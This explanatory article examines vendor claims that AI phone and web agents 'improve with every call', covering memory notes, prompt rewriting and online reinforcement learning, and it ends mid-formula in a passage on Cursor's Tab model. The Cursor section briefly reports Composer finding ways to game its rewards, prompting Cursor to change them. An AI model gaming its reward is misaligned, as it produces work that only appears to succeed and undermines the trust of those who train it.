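# AI agents that learn navigation from past interactions: what reinforcement learning on deployment data can and cannot guarantee

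## What is claimed, and what the agent has to do

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as pressing keys, clicking links or speaking, and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. A clinic's agent might call a health insurer to ask about a claim. It first has to get through the phone menu, the automated system that answers the call and tells callers which key to press for each option (known in the industry as interactive voice response, or IVR). Navigation here means finding a way through a menu, a website or a service conversation. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 500 million calls that people handled manually in 2024 just to verify insurance benefits in the United States. Waits on such calls frequently exceed 50 minutes.

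Firms that sell these agents often say that the agents get better with use. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large companies, gives a detailed account for phone menus in *Teaching agents to navigate janky IVR systems*. It writes that all its agents come with "memory so they improve with every call." It also describes a "learning loop" in which each call adds to a record of successes, failures and sticking points, which Sierra uses to improve navigation and retries. Sierra does not say exactly what changes as a result. ZenML's *AI Agents Navigating IVR Systems for Automated Outbound Calling* (2026), a third-party summary that dates the post to August 2026, lists further training of the model, rewritten prompts and new routing rules only as possibilities.

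The drug maker Amgen (2025) uses nearly the same words about Eva, an agent that phones insurers, saying it "improves with every call." Amgen is a little more specific about where the improvement occurs, pointing to a "knowledge graph", a store of linked facts about insurers that belongs to Infinitus, the company behind Eva's technology.

Vonage's *Combining AI and IVR for Better Customer Experiences* makes a broader claim about a different system, the AI menu that answers callers. "Every interaction is a learning opportunity," Vonage writes, adding that the system learns continuously, whenever it handles a call. But the article also advises buyers to test the system, fine-tune it as required and monitor it after launch, so it still needs a fair amount of human work.

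Sierra's *Rent the intelligence, own the relationship* describes "a compounding loop" in which every decision is treated as an experiment and every interaction makes the next one smarter. This is Sierra's strongest wording, and it is about a product that helps agents decide, for example, which offer to make to a subscriber who wants to cancel. It, too, is not about phone menus.

### Four statements inside "improves"

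A buyer could read "improves with every call" to mean that the agent stores information, behaves differently afterwards, performs better, or will keep improving. Each of these can be true while the next is false, so they need different evidence.

Storing information is the easiest to arrange, because a file only has to hold something new after the call. Infinitus shows that this can be useful even if navigation doesn't improve. According to *Infinitus silences the hold music*, a customer story by its database supplier, Neo4j, the system checks before dialling whether it already has a verified answer for this combination of insurer, plan, treatment and patient. If so, it returns that answer instead of calling. If the answer is missing or stale, the agent calls the insurer and stores what it learns. This makes some later calls unnecessary, which saves money. But when the agent does call, it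 may reach the same dead end as last time.

For behaviour to change, something has to read the stored information and act on it. If an agent used to press 2 and now presses 0, its behaviour has changed, but that alone doesn't show whether the new route is better, worse or just as good.

Better performance means the agent gets the right result more often on the same kind of task. Showing this requires comparing an agent that has experience with the same agent without it, on similar calls. Sierra's published test of phone-menu navigation compares agents with a built-in navigation feature switched on and off, so it does not measure what memory adds.

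The claim that an agent will keep improving is a forecast, and improvement "with every call" is a very demanding version of it because it allows no plateaus or bad weeks. Sierra's language about compounding and snowballs leans toward that version. But its product page, *Context Engine*, uses "only grows from here" to describe context, meaning the company's accumulated knowledge of its customers, which can grow for years while the agent's success rate stays flat.

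It is also unclear which system does the improving. In March 2026 Sierra introduced Ghostwriter, a separate agent that creates and optimises other agents. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a funding announcement from November, describes Ghostwriter as reviewing conversations, spotting opportunities and suggesting new experiments. If that is how a phone agent gets better, the agent on the line is not learning the way a human caller would. A second system studies its calls, and somebody presumably decides which suggestions to adopt. That may work well, and may even be safer, but it differs from what most people would picture on reading that an agent has memory and improves.

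### Getting through a phone menu

Sierra's description explains well why the task is harder than it looks. The call usually opens with a preamble, such as a legal notice or an instruction to press 2 for Spanish, and often the agent should not respond. If it answers too early, it misses the next part of the menu, but if it stays quiet too long, the phone system treats the line as empty and repeats the menu or times out. So each time the agent hears something, it has to work out whether it has heard a statement or a question, and whether to respond with words, digits or silence. On hold it has to stay silent, sometimes for a long time, which language models are not naturally good at.

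The agent also has to answer in a form the menu accepts. For a prompt such as "in a few words, tell me why you're calling", it should give keywords rather than a sentence. Many menus, especially when checking the caller's identity, accept only keypad tones, which must have the right length and spacing. Sierra gives the example of a member ID that contains letters when the menu takes only numbers. The agent can try again without the letter prefix, or without the suffix that marks a dependent.

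Some routes through a phone menu fail. A menu may tell callers to press 3 and then accept only speech. The right department may require an account number that the agent does not have, in which case no sequence of keys will reach the goal. An agent that calls at lunch or after hours can make every choice correctly and still reach nobody. Some companies refuse to serve automated callers, and Sierra's agents respond by identifying themselves and scheduling a callback with a person. Infinitus, by contrast, says that most of the larger insurers have dedicated lines or call centres for its agents, so two equally skilled agents can face different obstacles at the same insurer.

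Errors accumulate over the turns of a phone menu. *Transfer Learning for Generalizable Automated LLM Improvement Pipeline for IVR Navigation* (Ram, Kushner and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% accuracy per turn on calls to health insurers, compared with 79% for a human-designed prompt. If every mistake ended the call and mistakes were independent, an agent with 82% accuracy would get through four turns in only 45% of calls (0.82⁴). This estimate is pessimistic, because real menus let callers recover from some mistakes by repeating the question, but it helps show why an agent that does well on single turns can still complete disappointingly few calls.

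Finally, the agent has to notice when a person comes on the line. Hold music can stop mid-note with a "hello?", and many menus play recorded greetings during the hold that sound almost exactly like a member of staff. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) measured a related problem, which is telling who or what has picked up at the start of a call. The paper tested an older tool, the answering-machine detector in the open-source phone system Asterisk, on a public set of recordings. With its default settings, the detector labelled 65.8% of live people as machines, because anyone who says more than a word or two exceeds its limits. The paper's own system mislabelled only 7 of 241 live people on production calls, but it mistook 18 of 35 other AI systems for voicemail.

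On the public recordings, accuracy rose from 94.3% with a 5-second deadline to 98.2% with a 15-second one and then levelled off, so a system that commits within the usual three to five seconds decides before it has all the useful evidence. These results apply only loosely to the insurer's phone line, because just four of the 1,000 calls that Kumar and colleagues sampled from their company's traffic reached a phone menu, and none of the figures cover a person who answers after forty minutes of hold music. The trouble with AI systems at the other end of the call may matter more as insurers adopt them. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reported that the US insurer Guardian Life will use Sierra's agents for about 1 million calls a year on dental benefits, plus payments and claim checks.

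After reaching a person, the agent still has to get the information it called for. Kulkarni and colleagues published transcripts of 50 real calls that an AI agent made to insurers about patients' drug cover. In these calls, the menu is followed by a greeting, identification of the patient, a question about whether the plan is active, questions about each drug, and a request for the representative's name. The calls averaged 71 turns and ranged from 11 to 215. The insurer found the patient's record in 23 of the 50. In the other 27 the agent could not begin asking about cover, so an agent could navigate every menu perfectly and still learn nothing about cover in more than half of the calls. The researchers picked the 50 calls to span different outcomes, so 46% is not an estimate of how often such calls succeed in general.

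Website navigation is similar, with pages in place of prompts and clicks in place of key tones. The agent sees one page at a time, and each site has its own quirks and dead ends. Makers of web agents also make the same promise. Browser Use's *Web agents that actually learn* says that once one agent has worked out a site, "every future agent just knows it."

### The task in the terms of reinforcement learning

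Reinforcement learning methods learn from scored attempts, and their vocabulary is useful even when a vendor uses a simpler method. The *policy* is the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. In an agent that runs on a language model, the policy depends partly on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and partly on the written instructions the model receives. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, which for a phone agent includes everything it heard and did between dialling and hanging up. The *reward* is a number that scores the attempt, such as 1 if the agent came back with the correct claim status and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that tend to lead to high rewards become more likely.

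Adding a note such as "press 0 for this insurer" to the agent's instructions can also change its policy, without updating the model's weights. Sierra's wording could describe either this method or training that changes the weights.

Researchers call a phone agent's task *partially observable* because the agent has access to very little of what determines its success. It hears the current prompt and can keep a record of earlier ones, but it cannot see the rest of the menu, the staffing of the claims department or the contents of the insurer's database. Two calls can sound identical up to the moment of choice and still have different right answers, because in one of them the department is closed for lunch. Silence may mean that the menu is waiting for a key or that the call is on hold. The agent therefore cannot rely only on the last thing it heard. Sierra says that its agents judge whether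 a person has come on the line by combining an estimate of where they are in the menu with the latest words and the sound of the audio.

The result of a call can also be hidden. A representative reading out the status of the wrong claim sounds just like one reading out the status of the right claim, so a reward based only on the transcript may count both calls as successes.

### A call about a claim

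Suppose an agent repeatedly calls the same insurer to learn the status of claims. At one point in the menu, it can press 2 or 0. Pressing 2 yields the correct status in 60% of calls, and pressing 0 yields it in 75%. These hypothetical rates average over everything the agent cannot see, such as the time of day and who is on shift. The agent does not know the rates and can learn about them only from its own calls.

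If the agent presses 0 with probability *p*, and 2 otherwise, its expected success rate is

0.60 × (1 − *p*) + 0.75 × *p* = 0.60 + 0.15*p*.

The policy at this point in the menu is a single number, *p*, and improving the policy means raising *p*. An agent with no experience that picks each key with equal probability has *p* = 0.5 and succeeds in 67.5% of calls.

Now suppose the agent presses 2 on its first call and gets the right status. It saves a note that 2 works for this insurer and presses 2 from then on. The agent has stored information and changed its behavior because of an earlier call, but its success rate has fallen from 67.5% to 60%. Nothing malfunctioned, and the note is accurate, since 2 works most of the time.

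Trying each key once before settling on one favours the better key in only 30% of cases, when key 0 succeeds and key 2 fails. In 55% of cases both keys succeed or both fail, so the agent learns nothing about which is better. In the remaining 15% (0.60 × 0.25), key 2 succeeds and key 0 fails, so the results favour the worse key.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means continuing to try the option that currently looks worse in case the early results were a fluke. Sierra describes doing this in its customer-decision product, where a small number of decisions deliberately test alternatives, and concedes that exploration "may cost a little in the moment." Once the claims agent favours 0, every call on which it tries 2 instead gives up 15 percentage points of expected success. An agent that explores properly will therefore do worse on some calls than it could have, so "with every call"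 cannot be literally true of it.

The gains from this choice are also limited. The best possible learner reaches *p* = 1 and a success rate of 75%, and more calls will not raise that rate. To do better, the agent has to change something other than its choice of key, such as when it calls or how it handles the representative who picks up.

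## Learning without retraining: stored notes, saved routes and rewritten prompts

An agent can learn a better time to call from a single note, without changing the model's weights. If it rings a claims line at 8:40 and hears that the department opens at 9, it can save that fact, read it before the next call and wait until 9.

Much of what vendors call learning probably happens without retraining. Sierra says its agents remember which paths through a phone line work, when departments are actually open and how to reach the goal, all of which would fit in a few lines of text.

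### From a call to a note and back

Suppose the agent reaches the claims department by pressing 0 twice. A memory system records the trajectory, and a language model then reads the record and writes a lesson, such as "this line opens at 9; press 0 twice". The system stores the lesson under a label, perhaps the phone number. Before the next call to that number, it retrieves the lesson and adds it to the agent's instructions. If the lesson proves wrong on later calls, it has to be revised or deleted.

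Researchers have built detailed versions of this cycle for web agents. The agent in *Mango* (2026) saves its actions and its reflections on them, labelled with the web address. When it next visits that address, it retrieves them to avoid repeating its mistakes.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general advice. After each task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure and writes up to three lessons from it, which are strategies if the attempt succeeded and warnings if it failed. When a new task arrives, the system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the earlier task with the closest embedding and adds that task's lessons to the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank adds new lessons to the store without merging or removing old ones. The researchers kept it this simple to isolate the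 effect of the lessons' content, but a company whose phone lines change would have to add a way to merge or remove old lessons.

### How notes go wrong

A lesson can be wrong from the start, because nobody tells a deployed agent whether it succeeded. ReasoningBank relies on the model's own judgment, which matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed, although perfect labels gave the best result. Judging errors may do little harm when the advice is general, because "check the full order history" is sensible even if it comes from a mislabelled attempt. They matter more for specific instructions such as "press 0 twice".

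Correct verdicts don't guarantee correct lessons either. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ReasoningBank the true outcome of every task and then read the notes it produced. They found repeated recommendations to use APIs (interfaces for programs), though the agent could only use a browser. The model that wrote the notes had no information about that limit. For a phone agent, the equivalent would be a note advising it to email the insurer.

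Rewriting notes can also damage them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) had language models repeatedly condense solutions, which were always correct, into lessons. The lessons helped for a while or levelled off, then got worse, and some agents ended up performing worse than they did without memory. On a simulated shopping site, the raw trajectories held up better than the condensed versions, so the condensing was at fault.

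The agent also has to match each note to the right call. A phone number works well as a label unless it serves several departments, in which case a note about claims can turn up on a call about benefits. Systems that match by meaning can fail in more ways. *STALE* (2026) traces a case in which a user had moved from Seattle to Austin and the memory held entries about both cities. When a question still assumed Seattle, the system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and the answer opened with advice about Seattle.

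Retrieving more notes can lower an agent's success rate. On ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, success rose from 39.0% without memory to 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, but fell to 46.0% with lessons from two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise.

Even a correct, well-matched note stops working when the menu it describes changes. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) measured this effect on GitLab, a code-hosting site. They let agents build up memory on version 15.7, then froze that memory and moved the agents to newer versions. Agents with conventional memory systems scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower than in fresh runs on the new versions.

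Their own system, which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, lost 1.7 points on one newer version and gained 0.6 on the other. It stores each route as a numbered version with checks around the steps. If the page fails a check, the agent switches from the saved code for that step to a written description. The system retires routes that need too much repair but keeps them in case it has to roll back. A phone agent could do something similar by comparing the prompt it hears with the prompt in its notes before it presses 0.

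Dating every note and preferring the newest is only a partial fix, though it seems easier. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this and other repairs on real facts that change over time. When the dates were clean, using them ranked the current fact first, except for the facts that change most often. But the old fact remained in the retrieved text, contradicting the new one. Two set-ups that ranked the same fact first on every query differed by 29.5 and 65.6 points when a model had to answer from that text without seeing the dates. Deleting the old fact removes the contradiction, provided the system can tell that two notes concern the same fact. For a phone line, the system must recognise that "opens at 9" and "opens at 8" both give the same department's opening time before it can replace the first with the second.

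A more capable model doesn't necessarily protect against a bad note. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) studied agents whose retrieved memories conflicted with their current task. Different models followed these memories at similar rates, but the absolute damage was larger for the stronger agents, presumably because they had more successes to lose.

An agent that fails with a stale note might have failed without it, so *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) also ran its web tasks without notes. It counted an error as memory-associated only if the agent made it with a note but not without one. The tasks were short synthetic decisions, so the results don't show how often stale notes cause trouble on real websites. Running the same comparison over hundreds of tasks shows whether memory helps overall.

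### Do saved routes make web agents better?

An early paper, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), reported encouraging results on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. If so, the system extracted reusable routes and replaced the details with blanks, so that a search for dry cat food became a search for any product. New routes could build on earlier ones. For example, "find a place by its name" later supplied the first steps of "get the zip code of a place".

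With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best published agent that worked without human-written routes. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 or so tasks, after which the success rate levelled off. A much simpler method, which kept distinct sequences of actions and discarded invalid steps, scored 35.6%, so summarising doesn't explain the gain.

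Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the saved routes were wrong, because the agent's attempts were not always correct, and that these routes degraded its performance. In another variant, the agent could run a whole saved route as a single action. This causes problems in tasks such as booking a flight. After the agent types "New York", the site offers a list of nearby airports, but the agent continues the fixed sequence without looking at the list.

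A year later, *ReasoningBank* reported gains with three newer models, again using lessons based on the agent's own judgement of its attempts. Adding lessons from apparent failures to those from apparent successes raised the agent's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the WebArena experiments for both methods with GPT-5 mini and a better basic agent. They ran each experiment three times, whereas earlier work had typically reported a single run. They also tried the tasks in shuffled orders.

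| WebArena success rate (%) | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5 mini, usual task order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5 mini, one shuffled order | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |

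(Ouyang and colleagues left out the map tasks, so their rows cover 684 tasks rather than 812.)

In the usual order, ReasoningBank's gain shrank to 1.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). In the shuffled order, the agent did at least five points worse with either method than with no memory. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory started at about 75% success and fell below 40% after the first 150 tasks. An agent that meets the easy tasks first has a better chance of writing sound notes before it needs them, but callers and their claims don't arrive in order of difficulty.

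This test was favourable in one respect, because Ye and colleagues supplied true outcomes, which a live phone agent usually lacks. They recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling by giving the lesson-writing model clearer descriptions of the environment, feedback and detailed marking criteria.

Memory also made results less predictable. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and all the sites tested, this gap widened in 17 of 24 comparisons. The agent records an early lucky success in a note, which then shapes later attempts, much as the claims agent settled on the worse key after one successful call. Two clinics that buy the same agent could therefore end up with noticeably different ones.

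Models also improve for reasons unrelated to memory. Ye and colleagues' newer agent scored 55.3% without memory on the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, more than the 53.9% that ReasoningBank had reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vendor that upgrades its model and adds memory in the same quarter will see success go up and may credit the wrong change.

These results count against general advice, but they are less informative about phone notes. ReasoningBank's prompt excludes lessons that mention specific websites, which rules out the equivalent of "this line opens at 9". A stronger model may already apply most of the general strategies without notes, but it can't predict when one insurer's claims department closes for lunch. Notes with such details could well help more than the general lessons did on WebArena.

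How well condensed memory works also depends on the kind of task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared four memory systems with a simpler method, which shows the agent full records of the most similar past attempts. The experiment used a small model and froze the memory before testing. Condensed routes and strategies could beat the full records on web tasks, but several of the memory systems did worse than the full records on tasks that involve calling software tools.

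Some newer work avoids self-judged lessons. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reuses past attempts that a checker has approved, and writes a note from the selected attempt for the current task. Its compute total excludes collecting the approved attempts. Benchmarks include a checker with their tasks, but for a phone call someone would have to check whether the claim status was right.

### Rewriting the instructions

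A company can instead improve the agent's standing instructions, usually called the *prompt*, which affect every call rather than only those that retrieve a particular note. One common method is to test a prompt on examples with known answers, ask a language model to suggest changes based on the errors, and keep a change if it raises the score.

Ram and colleagues built a pipeline that takes phone-menu prompts developed for one department and adapts them to another. It reached 82% accuracy per turn, three points higher than the human-written prompt. Over four turns, on the same pessimistic assumption as before, that difference raises the share of calls that get through from 39% to 45%.

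The pipeline depended on a small set of examples that people had labelled. It is evidence that software can automate much of the work of adapting a prompt, which is useful to a company that keeps adding departments. Live calls arrive without labels, so the result isn't evidence that an agent will improve from them alone.

Prompt changes also carry a wider risk than notes. A new rule to wait longer before speaking might help with one insurer's long preamble but cause time-outs at another. A note stored under the first insurer's number would not affect calls to the second.

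### Asking a person to approve each lesson

A company can also have a person review a lesson before it enters the agent's memory. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes this design for an agent that answers questions about sales data. A user asked how many orders the company had in 2025, and the agent answered 11,450 when the correct figure was 10,891. The user clicked thumbs-down and wrote that the count looked too high.

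A language model then compared the complaint with the record of what the agent had done. It flagged that the count might include test orders and drafted a question about this instead of inventing a rule. Someone responsible for the data answered it and approved a lesson to exclude test orders from all metrics. Snowflake stored the lesson, and when another user asked about the first half of 2026, the agent retrieved it and gave the right number.

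Snowflake put 33 new questions to the agent with three approved lessons and to an identical agent without them. Accuracy was 100% with the lessons and 48% without. This was a vendor's demonstration on synthetic data, and the lessons supplied three business rules that Snowflake had deliberately withheld from the agent. The result shows that approved lessons work when the missing knowledge fits in a sentence and the reviewer knows it, but not how much they would help an agent whose mistakes have many causes.

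The reviewer's job is harder on phone calls, because someone at the clinic may not know whether pressing 0 twice is still the best route and would have to ring the insurer or look at several calls to find out. Approval is a good defence against bad lessons that someone proposes, but the process starts with a user noticing a mistake, so it doesn't address errors that no one reports. A user might notice that an order count looks too high but miss that the agent gave the status of the wrong claim, which can look normal.

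### Notes compared with retraining

Adding a note is much faster than retraining. An agent can use a new note on its next call, while retraining requires scored calls, a training run and some testing before release. If an insurer changes its menu on Monday morning, a note can be in place that afternoon.

A stored lesson reaches only the customers who share the store. Every clinic that calls a given insurer hears much the same phone menu, so a vendor could let them all use one set of notes, as Browser Use promises for websites. The vendor would have to keep patients' details out of the notes, and a mistake in a note would affect every clinic. If each customer had a separate store, new customers would start with no notes. Retraining a shared model removes the retrieval step and spreads each lesson to every customer, including those for whom it is wrong.

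Notes are also easier to inspect than a model's weights, which can't be read as sentences. A person can read "press 0 twice" and ring the line to check, and Ye and colleagues found the misguided API advice by reading what the system had stored. But a stored note doesn't prove that the agent followed it, so El Hattami and colleagues record which saved steps ran, which checks they passed and where the agent fell back on written instructions.

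A bad note is simple to undo in principle, because deleting it stops it from directly influencing the next call. But other notes that the agent wrote while following the bad one may remain, and errors can spread through a memory this way. A company can undo retraining by returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, but it then loses whatever else the model has learned since.

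Correcting a note is riskier than deleting it. El Hattami and colleagues let several systems repair saved routes that had stopped working and counted regressions, meaning tasks that broke after a repair. The regression rate was 4.2% for their system, which tests a repair before accepting it, and 15.0% to 17.0% for the conventional memory systems.

### Are notes enough?

Some people in the field expect that models will never need to update their weights from deployment. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay, explains their argument before disagreeing with it. New employees often take six months or more to become productive. A model that could hold six months of work in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, could learn the job by reading, with its weights fixed. Context windows have grown a great deal, and models keep getting better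 at using what is in them.

The essay objects that a record that grows with every user and every day can't be scaled up indefinitely. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saying that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when serving long ones. It argues that AI companies throw away their most valuable data, which comes from deployment, where the mistakes that matter in real organisations show up.

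The storage objection is weak for phone menus, because an agent calling one insurer needs to load only that insurer's notes, even if the database holds thousands of others. The argument about compression is stronger. Language models can compress experience into text, but the experiments with repeatedly rewritten notes suggest that they do it unreliably. ReasoningBank's scores also fell with extra lessons, so simply supplying more may make results worse. Neither result shows that compressing the same experience into weights would work better, and newer models may handle long contexts well enough that both results matter less.

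The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Opening hours and menu routes are small facts that change without warning, so they belong in notes even if retraining becomes cheap. An agent can also store a note to listen for a live "hello?" after forty minutes of hold music, but the note won't make it much better at telling a person from a recording. For that, a company will probably have to train the agent's main model or a separate detector on a large number of calls.

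## Retraining the model on live conversations

A company that retrains its agent's model on live conversations repeats the same loop:

1. Serve one checkpoint to real users or callers.
2. Record the trajectories it produces.
3. Score each trajectory. This score is the recorded reward.
4. Adjust the weights so that actions from attempts that scored above average become more likely, and actions from attempts that scored below average become less likely.
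5. Test the new checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks, in case something else got worse.
6. Deploy it and start again.

The agent can learn without being told what it should have done. A language model picks its words and actions partly at random, so over many calls it tries different responses at the same point in a menu, and the scores show which tend to work.

### One update on the claims call

The usual tool for step 4 is the *policy gradient*, a formula for the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward rises fastest:

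∇*J*(θ) = E[(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here θ stands for the weights, *J* for the average reward, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. *R* is the reward for an attempt, and *b* is a baseline, typically the average reward. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights, and E means an average over attempts by the current policy. Subtracting *b* leaves the true slope unchanged but makes its estimates less noisy.

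In the claims example, pressing 0 gets the correct status in 75% of calls and pressing 2 gets it in 60%. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which is the log-odds of pressing 0, or log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of pressing 0. The agent starts by pressing each key half the time, so θ starts at 0. The slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − *p* for pressing 0 and −*p* for pressing 2, so the slopes start at 0.5 and −0.5.

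The average reward is 0.675, so pressing 0 scores 0.075 above average and pressing 2 scores 0.075 below it. Each key accounts for half the calls, which gives a slope of

0.5 × 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.075) × (−0.5) = 0.0375.

With a step size of 4, θ rises by 0.15 and the probability of pressing 0 rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15)) = 0.537. The expected success rate rises from 67.5% to 68.1%. Both halves of the sum increase θ, because making a poor key less likely makes the other one more likely.

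If the agent repeats this update with the exact slope each time, the probability *p* of pressing 0 passes 0.9 after 22 updates. The steps get smaller because the slope, 0.15*p*(1 − *p*), shrinks as *p* approaches 1.

### Noisy scores and stale data

That calculation used the true success rates, which the agent doesn't know. A real call returns only a reward of 1 or 0. If the agent presses 2 and happens to get the right status, the update makes 2 more likely. When the agent presses each key half the time, 42.5% of single calls push it the wrong way, either because pressing 0 failed (12.5%) or because pressing 2 succeeded (30%). Averaging over 10 calls still gives the wrong direction about 30% of the time. With 100 calls, the figure falls to about 5%.

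Learning is harder for a real agent because it makes many choices per call and may get only one score at the end. The insurer calls that Kulkarni and colleagues published averaged 71 turns. If a call fails because the representative was in a hurry, the update makes every choice in that call less likely, including the good ones. These mistakes cancel out only over a large batch of calls.

The formula also requires *on-policy* data, meaning calls made by the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose the agent has learned to press 0 in 90% of calls, but the company reuses calls from when the agent pressed each key half the time. The true slope is now 0.0135, but the old calls give 0.0375, so the update is nearly three times too large. If the company forgets to subtract the average reward, the old calls give a negative slope, and the agent learns to press 2.

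Engineers can correct for this by weighting each old call by how much more or less likely the current policy is than the old one to take the same action. But the weights become extreme when the two policies differ a lot, which makes the estimate noisy again. Redeploying often and training on fresh calls is simpler, provided there are enough of them.

### Phone systems that learned from callers

Researchers trained phone systems on live calls long before capable language models existed. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. The designers left 42 decisions open, each with two reasonable options. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" or ask for a specific activity, and it could check whether it had understood the caller or move on.

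During 311 training calls, made by 54 AT&T employees, NJFun chose between these options at random. The researchers used the results to estimate how callers responded to each choice, calculated the best policy from those estimates, and tested it on 21 new people. NJFun learned in a single round rather than a continuous loop, and without the policy gradient, but it also tried different actions with callers and used the results to improve its policy.

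The share of calls in which NJFun looked up exactly what the caller had been asked to find rose from 52% to 64%. This increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though the improvement was significant on a looser measure that gave partial credit. Callers' own ratings did not improve. The 52% is also a weak baseline because it comes from a system that chose at random, and an expert's hand-written policy might have beaten it.

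Each NJFun caller had an assigned task, so the researchers could check from the logs whether the system had completed it. Commercial phone agents lack this check. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) explain in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that paid callers often gave inaccurate ratings and real callers didn't want to stay on the line to give ratings, which made learning unstable. A 2013 system dealt with unreliable ratings by keeping only the calls in which the caller's rating agreed with a check of the assigned task. This wasted data, and it can't work when nobody knows what the caller wanted.

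Su and colleagues at Cambridge built a phone system that recommended restaurants and updated its policy after every call. The reward was 20 for success, minus 1 for each turn, so a successful eight-turn call earned 12 and a failed call of the same length earned −8. The system also learned to estimate whether a call had succeeded, and asked callers for a rating only when its estimate was uncertain.

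Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, learned from users on a much larger scale but without retraining its language-understanding models. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) describe a system that learned from users who rephrased failed requests. When Alexa heard "play maj and dragons" and found nothing, some users tried again with "play imagine dragons". The system searched three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers for such rephrasings, treating requests no more than 45 seconds apart as one session. It counted a session as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise.

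From these counts, the system estimated how likely users were to move from one request to another and then succeed. If this was more likely than success with the original request, the system stored the second request as a rewrite, and Alexa silently replaced the first with the second for everyone. A daily job updated the database and removed rewrites that did significantly worse than leaving the request unchanged.

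In A/B tests on live traffic, the rewrites reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30% and helped 11.8 times as often as they hurt. This is strong evidence that a deployed system can improve from its users' behaviour. However, the improvement was in a table of replacements, which is more like a menu agent's saved phone routes than like retraining.

The success of the rewrites also made later learning harder. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, a 2022 follow-up from Alexa, points out that once the system rewrites a request, users react to the rewrite, so the new logs no longer show what would have happened without it. A system that ignores this makes more errors over time.

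### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented commercial example of retraining on live use comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust the weights, and tests the result on several benchmarks, including its own. If nothing is significantly worse, it deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day and keep its training data almost entirely on-policy. Even so, Jackson and colleagues say that the objective is noisy and requires large batches, and that stale data would raise the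 risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. It doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error or the original rates, so outsiders can't judge how certain the gains were or how large they were in absolute terms. But an A/B test is a much better basis for claiming improvement than a graph of success over time, because both groups of users work in the same week on the same kinds of problems.

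The gains are modest for such a large operation, and they don't show how long a model can keep improving this way. Cursor also had to change its rewards after Composer found ways to game them. Composer still gets most of its training in simulated coding environments. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

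Cursor had already used the approach on a simpler product, an autocomplete model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *q*, the expected reward for showing it is

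0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25.

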